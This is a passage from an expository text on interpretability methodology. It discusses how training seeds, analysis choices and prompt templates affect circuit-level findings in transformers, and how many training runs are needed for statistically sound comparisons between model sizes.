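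The number of heads did vary in a harder task, where the model has to look up a token's partner and then the partner's partner. In one five-layer model, layers 1, 3 and 4 carried out the main steps, and layer 2 helped with some extra operations. Removing all such extra operations from this model's circuit cut its accuracy from 92% to 59%. A second model used only layers 1, 2 and 3. These are only two models, and they may differ in more than their seeds.

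### Averages that describe no model

When different seeds lead to different algorithms, an average over seeds may not describe any of the models. Depending on the seed, a sorting model with one head per layer needs either one head or two. If 26% of the models need two, the average is 1.26 heads.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found the same problem in measures of performance. They trained transformers of several sizes from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the results were bimodal, meaning that they formed two clusters, one of runs that coped with the longer numbers and one of runs that failed. If a share $p$ of runs succeeds with average accuracy $s$ and the rest have average accuracy $f$, the overall mean is

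$$ps + (1-p)f .$$

With $p = 0.5$, $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0$, the mean is 45%, although no model scores anywhere near that.

As models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size. Some seeds succeeded in much smaller models. A researcher with one run per size would probably see a jump too, and might mistake it for the size at which the task becomes learnable. Success first became possible at three layers when the researchers varied the number of layers, and at two heads per layer when they varied the number of heads. On a separate counting task, performance jumped suddenly with size for one seed and rose steadily for another, with the same data and settings.

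Strict scoring can also create two clusters artificially, because one wrong digit makes a whole sum wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer, and still found two clusters. Studies of concentration need a similar check, because a cutoff such as 80% could split a continuous range of models in two. If the clusters are real, the share of runs in each cluster and the typical result within it are more informative than a single mean.

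When trained models cluster by performance, the clusters can reflect different learned rules. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 270 small transformers trained to judge strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was correctly nested, or had neither property, so a model could learn to count brackets or to check the nesting. All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training. On strings such as "))((", where the two rules give different answers, most models clustered around one rule or the other, and a few went by the first bracket alone.

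One-layer models never learned the nesting rule. Models with two or three layers could learn either nesting or counting, depending on the seed and other settings, and two-layer models learned nesting more often than three-layer models did. Weight decay made nesting more common in two-layer models and counting more common in three-layer models.

Li and colleagues could usually predict that a model would follow the nesting rule if one of its heads tracked where the nesting broke down. Yet ablation showed that some of these heads worked against the rule.

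### Tasks on which seeds agree

The learned algorithm does not always depend on the seed. Every sorting model of width 32 used both heads, and every one-layer bracket model trained with weight decay learned to count. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) breaks the formation of induction heads into sub-circuits, such as one for matching tokens and one for copying them. Its main results on these sub-circuits held across five seeds.

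A one-layer model can solve a simplified version of indirect object identification (IOI) with two attention heads. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reduced the task to sequences such as "John Mary John", which the model should complete with "Mary". A model with one head gave each name a probability of about 50%, while one with two heads and the same number of parameters was always right.

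The two heads do different jobs. One attends to both names at the start and writes roughly their sum. The other attends to the last name and to the name that is not repeated, and writes roughly the right name minus the wrong one. Adding the outputs cancels the wrong name:

$$(\text{Mary} + \text{John}) + (\text{Mary} - \text{John}) = 2\,\text{Mary}.$$

The cancellation is only approximate in the trained model, because the second head also writes some of the sum.

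This circuit is minimal for a one-layer model, but training can also find others. Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each. It could have used the same sum and difference, but its second head relied on the first head's output. Cutting that output from the second head's queries reduced accuracy by about 100%, and cutting it from the values reduced accuracy by 93%. Adhikari takes this as a hint that training finds such a two-step circuit more easily. Adhikari doesn't report training either model with more than one seed, so other runs might have learned something else. Every training batch also contained all 60 possible sequences, so perfect accuracy does not show that the models would handle new names.

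GPT-2 small uses 26 heads for IOI, and Adhikari suggests that training on many tasks may make circuits more complex than a single task requires. But the tasks also differ, because the small model handles six names in a fixed pattern, while GPT-2 small has to find the names in ordinary sentences.

The toy experiments suggest that the seed affects which algorithm a model learns when several algorithms fit the training data and are about equally easy to learn. Spare capacity makes more algorithms possible, but it doesn't by itself make the outcome random. The widest sorting models had the most spare capacity, and all of them learned the one-head algorithm. The seed mattered most at intermediate widths, where neither algorithm was clearly easier to learn.

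### From toy models to language models

Gatmiry and colleagues leave open whether the seed also selects algorithms in larger models trained on natural data. One reason to expect it is that larger models have many more places to put a circuit. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the number of ways to pair a head with one in a later layer is

$$H^2\,\frac{L(L-1)}{2}.$$

The number of possible two-head circuits with heads in different layers is 3 for the three-layer model of Musat and colleagues, 240 for Pythia 14M and 9,504 for Pythia 160M. A language model can also keep several of these circuits at once, so the seed may affect how many redundant circuits form as well as which ones.

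However, natural text is more varied than the toy data. It probably contains more cases where two rules give different answers, so the seed would less often determine which rule a model learns. Researchers have found simple types of head, such as previous-token heads, in every retrained language model they have examined.

Zhao and colleagues provide the closest test in language models. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each model size and data mixture. When 10% of the data were multiple-choice questions, the smaller model's runs formed two clusters, one scoring almost 0% because the models did not answer in the required format, and the other scoring at or above 25%, the level of guessing.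 All runs of the larger model scored about 25% or more. A comparison based on one run per size could therefore have found either a large difference or almost none. Because most of the weights were the same in every run, the experiment cannot show how much models trained from scratch would vary. It also measured only the models' answers, so it does not show whether the two clusters used different heads.

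Biderman and colleagues argue that a scientific theory should describe mechanisms at a level of detail that stays the same between runs. This is easy for the three induction circuits, since every run learns to match a token and copy its successor, whichever layers it uses. The sorting models also share a description, but it cannot include the number of heads. A claim about concentration in these models therefore has to be about the share of runs that learn each algorithm.

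## Telling seed effects from measurement noise, and how many seeds a comparison needs

Estimating the share of runs that learn each algorithm, or the average difference between two model sizes, requires several training runs per size and a reliable measurement of each run. If two analyses of the same trained model can yield counts of three and seven heads, a difference of four heads between two training runs may be entirely measurement noise.

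A head count can depend on the training seed, on the analysis seed (the random choices made while studying a finished model) and on the prompts. Prompts are a separate source of variation because researchers choose a template's wording rather than drawing it at random, and a new wording can change what the model has to do.

Suppose a researcher trains $n$ runs of one size and analyses each run $m$ times. Let $\sigma_T$ be the standard deviation between training runs and $\sigma_M$ the standard deviation between repeated analyses of the same run. The standard error of the average for that size is then

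$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_M^2}{nm}}.$$

For example, if $\sigma_T$ is 0.12 and $\sigma_M$ is 0.09 for the top head's share of the total effect, one run analysed once has a standard error of 0.15. Analysing that run 100 times only lowers the error to 0.12, because repeated analysis leaves the $\sigma_T$ term unchanged. Training ten runs and analysing each once lowers it to 0.05.

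### Random choices in the analysis of one model

The second term can still be large. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested induction in Pythia 1B by ablating 11 heads that attend to the token the model should copy. As a control, Xu ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers. The intact model predicted the right token 4% of the time. Ablating the induction heads lowered this to zero, while ablating the first random set raised it to 36%. Xu then tested eight more random sets, and accuracy averaged 8% across them, ranging from 0.65% to 28.3%.

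With the same model and test text every time, the gap between the induction heads and the control was 36 percentage points with the first draw and averaged 8 points with the others. Xu tried three further experiments but could not explain why removing some heads helps. In OLMo 1B, the same eight extra draws stayed between 0.75% and 1.95%, so a single draw was enough there.

Xu recommends at least five draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one sufficient otherwise. That rule seems too lenient. If the first draw in Pythia 1B had been near 4%, Xu would have had no reason to draw again and would have missed the spread.

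The choice of control also matters when comparing training runs. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model from six seeds to recall a code word from earlier in the text, and the important heads differed between runs. In one run, the important heads were four in layer 0. Ablating the heads with the same numbers in a second run cut its accuracy from 53% to 25%, and Xu concluded that both runs use these heads. But head numbers are arbitrary across runs, so the second run more likely depends on layer 0 in general. Ablating other heads in layer 0 would have tested this, but the random control heads for that run came from layers 6 and 7.

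Automated searches for circuits add another source of randomness. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched a single trained GPT-2 for small sets of connections that can perform the indirect object identification (IOI) task alone. Twenty searches from different random starts found circuits that were 99.95% accurate on average. Of the 6,560 connections that appeared in at least one of these circuits, only 20 (0.30%) appeared in all of them. Penalising overlap produced two circuits that were both 100% accurate and shared 4.1% of their connections.

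They conclude that a language model has many different mechanisms for one task. But the low percentages overstate the disagreement. GPT-2 has about 32,500 connections in this analysis, and each circuit had about 987. Twenty random sets of that size would almost certainly have no connection common to all of them, and together they would cover about 15,000 connections, compared with 6,560 for the circuits. Even the two circuits found with the penalty overlapped about twice as much as two random sets would.

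The second of those circuits is not simply a spare copy of the first. Removing the first circuit leaves more than 90% of the second in place, yet the model's accuracy falls to 46%, about the level of guessing. The second circuit therefore works on its own but not when the rest of the damaged model is also running.

Different circuits from two training runs are still weak evidence that the runs differ. Chen and colleagues also tested ACDC, a method that removes connections one at a time. Changing only the order in which it went through the heads of each layer changed the resulting circuit, and only 174 of 608 connections appeared in every circuit. Ablating every head directly avoids this search and can give much more consistent results. For example, Huang's ranking of the heads in GPT-2 small was almost the same on two halves of the prompts.

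A new analysis seed is useful only if it changes something in the analysis. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) selected important heads in one trained Pythia 410M with several analysis seeds. In three of their four conditions the prompts contained nothing random, so every seed gave the same heads. In the fourth, the prompts listed symbols in random order, and two of the selected sets shared only five of nine heads. The researchers point out that the agreement in the other three conditions does not show whether new prompts would give the same heads.

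### How prompts change the heads that matter

Their experiment also shows how much a measure of concentration can depend on the prompt. Each prompt contained 200 symbols, a mix of Bs and Cs. The researchers measured how the model's preference between two answer words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150, then looked for the fewest heads, up to 12, that accounted for this change.

Ablating one head removed 91% of the effect when all the Bs came first, but ablating 12 heads removed only 66% when all the Cs came first. This difference came from changing the order of the symbols in a single model, though it would be a striking result in a comparison of model sizes. The total change in preference was also much smaller with the Bs first (0.24) than with the Cs first (1.97), so the single head had much less to account for.

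Ordinary sentences can have a similar effect. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separately identified a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences testing subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The sentences came from several templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports distinct families of circuits for IOI as well. The circuits depend partly on whether the text mentions "John and Mary" or "Mary and John" before John gives the drink. One name-mover head has the same role in both cases but reads very different signals.

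A researcher who uses only one template could therefore find a size difference that disappears or reverses under another template. Drawing more sentences from the same template would not reveal this. Averaging over templates can also mislead, because the average may combine two circuits that the model never uses together.

Other evidence suggests that prompts matter less. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks in five models. They counted whole components (heads and MLPs) instead of connections. For a typical model and task, about 89% of the components in an example's circuit also appeared in at least half of the other examples' circuits. This is limited evidence about heads, because MLPs made up more than 90% of the circuits in two of the models.

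Li and Subramani also compared two methods of scoring components. For the same model and task, the circuits from the two methods had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits for two different tasks, both found with the first method, had an overlap of 0.56. A comparison between seeds or sizes should therefore use the same method for every model.

Researchers can use a bootstrap to estimate how much their results depend on the choice of sentences, as Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) do in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They draw sentences at random from the original set, allowing repeats, to make a new set of the same size, and then rerun the whole analysis. They do this 100 times and measure the spread of the results. This spread does not show how the results would change with a template that the original set does not contain.

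Some variation between sentences is harmless. Wu and colleagues found a sentence on which a circuit's error was 20 times the size of the effect it should have reproduced, although the same method did well on most similar sentences. They showed that such extreme values usually arise when the effect is close to zero, because dividing by it magnifies a small error. Measures of concentration can have the same problem. Suppose ablating a head removes 2.0 from an effect of 4.0 on one sentence, and 0.3 from an effect of 0.1 on another. It is better to divide the total loss by the total effect, which gives 56%, than to average the two percentages, which gives 175%.

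### Why a striking first result tends to shrink

Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, gives a clear example of a result that shrank when repeated. Bektursun used one layer of Gemma 4 31B, a language model trained on text, as part of an agent that controls a simulated robot. Head 28 in that layer attends strongly to matching words in English text, and Bektursun tested whether the robot agent also relied on it.

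The intact agent succeeded in 19 of 30 attempts. It succeeded in 3 with head 28 ablated and in 14 with a control head ablated. Ablating head 28 therefore reduced successes by 16 and ablating the control head reduced them by 5, a ratio of 3.2. Bektursun then trained the agent from five seeds, including the original one. Across these seeds, the ratio averaged 1.82 and ranged from 1.17 to 3.20.

The original run was the most extreme of the five, and the other four average only about 1.5. Head 28 mattered more than the control head in all five runs, and a one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.039. The direction of the effect looks fairly reliable, but the first estimate of its size was much too high.

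Bektursun kept the Gemma layer's weights fixed and trained only the parts around it, which feed robot data into the layer and turn its output into actions. The experiment therefore shows how much the importance of a fixed head varies when other parts of a system learn to use it, but not how much Gemma's own heads would vary between training runs.

First results tend to shrink when an experiment is repeated, because people choose to pursue the striking ones. A result can look striking because the true effect is large, because chance exaggerated it, or both, and repeating the experiment reproduces only the true effect.

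The bias can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that the top head's share is on average 0.10 higher in large models than in small ones, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs at each size. If many teams compare one run of each size, and only those that find a difference above 0.20 publish it, the published differences will average 0.34. Repeating those comparisons with new seeds would give an average of 0.10.

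Measurement noise contributes to the same bias. If Bektursun's agent had failed two more attempts with the control head ablated, the first ratio would have been 2.3 instead of 3.2. The ratio also depends on the choice of control. Ablating head 28 reduced performance by 53 percentage points, while ablating a head in that layer reduced it by 26 on average, a ratio of about 2. The ratio was only 1.2 against a control head with similarly large output weights.

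### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs needed depends on how large the difference between model sizes is relative to the spread between seeds. Nobody has measured that spread for the top head's share in language models, so the numbers here are again illustrative. Assume that the share averages 0.40 in small models and 0.50 in large ones, with a standard deviation across runs of 0.15 at both sizes.

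The difference between one large and one small run has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of $0.15\sqrt{2} = 0.21$. If the values are roughly normally distributed, the difference will be negative 32% of the time, and a team with one run per size would then report the wrong direction.

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the approximate number of runs per size is

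$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the true difference. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.10$, this gives about 36. The table shows how quickly the requirement falls as the difference grows.

| True difference in average share | Chance that one run per size gives the wrong order | Runs per size for 80% power |
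|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 41% | 142 |
| 0.10 | 32% | 36 |
| 0.20 | 17% | 9 |
| 0.30 | 8% | 4 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is small, so five or six runs would be safer than four in the last row.

More precise measurement can reduce the number of training runs a comparison needs. In the earlier example, where the standard deviation is 0.09 from the analysis and 0.12 from the training seed, averaging five analyses of each run reduces the number from 36 to 26.

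A permutation test avoids assuming a normal distribution. It asks how often the observed difference, or a larger one, would arise if the labels "small" and "large" had been assigned to the runs at random. With $n$ runs per size, the most extreme result possible is that every large model has a higher share than every small one. Only one of the possible labellings produces that result, so the smallest one-sided p-value is

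$$\frac{1}{\binom{2n}{n}}.$$

The smallest p-value this test can produce is 1/2 with one run per size, 1/20 with three and 1/70 with four. With one run per size, the test can't provide evidence of a difference, however large the gap. Three runs per size can just reach the 5% level, and only if the two groups don't overlap.

Adding runs of the small model alone helps only a little. The Pythia family has ten runs at 410 million parameters and one at 1 billion. Even if the 1B run had a higher share than all ten 410M runs, the p-value would be 1/11, or about 9%.

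Some claims are about how often a property appears across seeds, such as "models of this size have an induction head". If all $n$ runs show the property, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on its true rate $p$ is the solution of $p^n = 0.05$. This limit is about 72% for nine successes in nine seeds, but only 5% for one success in one seed. Showing that the rate is above 90% would take 29 successes in 29 runs.

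Training with too few seeds can also miss a less common algorithm. In one set-up of Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting experiment, 26% of models needed two heads. At that rate, a single run would miss the two-head algorithm 74% of the time, and ten runs would all miss it about 5% of the time.

### A design for comparing two sizes

A good comparison follows from these calculations:

1. **Choose models that differ in little except size, with several training seeds at each size.** If large models are too expensive for equal numbers, extra small ones help a little. With three large runs and the illustrative spread of 0.15, increasing the small runs from 3 to 30 reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.12 to 0.09.
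2. **Fix the method before looking at the results.** This includes the ablation, the measure of concentration, and a rule for runs that fail. In an earlier experiment by Bektursun, three seeds reached peak success rates of 96%, 88% and 0%. An agent that never succeeds has no performance to lose, so an ablation can't show which heads it relies on.
3. **Give every run the same prompts.** The set should include several templates, with a separate result for each. Researchers should choose the important heads on one part of the set and measure their effects on another.
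4. **Repeat the analysis of each run with several analysis seeds.** These repeats should vary the control heads and any random step in the search. Their average counts as one observation, since three training runs with twenty analyses each are still three runs, not sixty.
5. **Report every run.** A list of individual results lets readers see outliers, failed runs and separate clusters that an average would hide.

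The first few runs can give a rough idea of the spread, but a standard deviation estimated from three runs is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval extends from about half to six times the estimate. With ten runs, the interval narrows to 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

Researchers could apply this design now to the Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which have the same number of layers and heads and ten public runs each. With the illustrative spread of 0.15, a comparison of ten runs per size would detect a difference of about 0.19 in the top head's share 80% of the time, but a difference of 0.10 only about 30% of the time. If the comparison finds no significant difference, reporting the confidence interval is therefore more useful than saying that the sizes do not differ.

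### When one run is enough

A single training run can show that something is possible or refute a claim about all models of a given size. For example, one model that performs induction with a single head proves that a model of that size can do so. The statistical limits above apply to claims about what is typical.

Another question is how one particular model works, for example when a company has to explain a model it has deployed. The training seed is then irrelevant, but the analysis seed and the prompts still matter. An explanation based on one template could fail on the sentences that users write.

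Training more seeds of a large model takes a lot of computation. Pythia 12B and Pythia 410M were trained on the same amount of text, so one run of the larger model takes roughly 29 times as much computation. A team with enough computation for ten runs may also learn more from ten different models than from ten seeds of one. Trott notes that the available models are not a representative sample of possible models, because research and commercial interests determine which ones people train. Ten more seeds of one Pythia model would not make the sample more representative.

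One run per size can support a claim about a trend if there are enough sizes. If size has no effect, all orderings of $k$ models by concentration should be about equally likely, so the chance that concentration rises at every step is $1/k!$, which is 1/6 with three sizes, 1/24 with four and 1/120 with five. A steady rise over five sizes would therefore be good evidence of a trend, although differences in the models' shapes could still explain it. It would not show that any particular pair of neighbouring sizes differs.

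Limited compute is a much weaker reason for using only one analysis seed or template than for using only one training seed. Xu's eight extra control draws required no training, and including them lowers the average control result from 36% to about 11%.
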